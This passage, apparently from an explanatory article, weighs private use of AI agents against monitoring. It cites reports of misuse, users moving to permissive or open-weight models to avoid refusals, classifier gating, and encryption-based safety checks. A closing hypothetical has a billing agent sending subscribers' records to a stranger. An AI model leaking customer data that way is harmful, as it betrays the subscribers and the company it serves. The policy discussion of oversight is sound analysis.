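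| Outside auditor | Whatever the parties agree to show | Depends on access to the code and records | Events after the audit |

### Should anyone be watching?

There is a reasonable case for private computing with no inspection. The maker of a word processor doesn't read its customers' letters, and the subscription company is already legally responsible for what it does with its agent. Once a system can report one kind of content, its owner or a government could make it report other kinds. Inspection also catches many innocent people. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

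Determined people may also switch to a less restricted model. The developers of the chikungunya platform used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it without a monitor, so strict rules for closed models may mostly burden customers who obey them.

The argument against letting powerful agents run unseen is that, unlike a word processor, they can harm people who never agreed to the risk, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. The scientists and criminals in Anthropic's report went to considerable trouble to use Claude, which suggests that they thought the alternatives were worse. In a case involving bird flu, Anthropic's classifiers kept a researcher on its weakest models, which the company estimates gave mainly clerical help. For advanced biology, Anthropic considers it necessary to verify users'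 identities and retain data, which it calls "rudimentary observability".

The case for privacy is stronger for the billing repair, because the company has good reason to watch its own agent and a moderately capable model can do the work. Monitoring by someone other than the customer becomes more important as the agent becomes more capable of attacking outsiders, because the customer may be the attacker.

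In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, if the billing agent sent subscribers' records to a stranger, a developer that knew only the alert's category and severity couldn't work out why the model had done it. The subscription company would have to decide whether to share that session, perhaps with its subscribers' names removed, so that the developer could correct the fault for everyone else.
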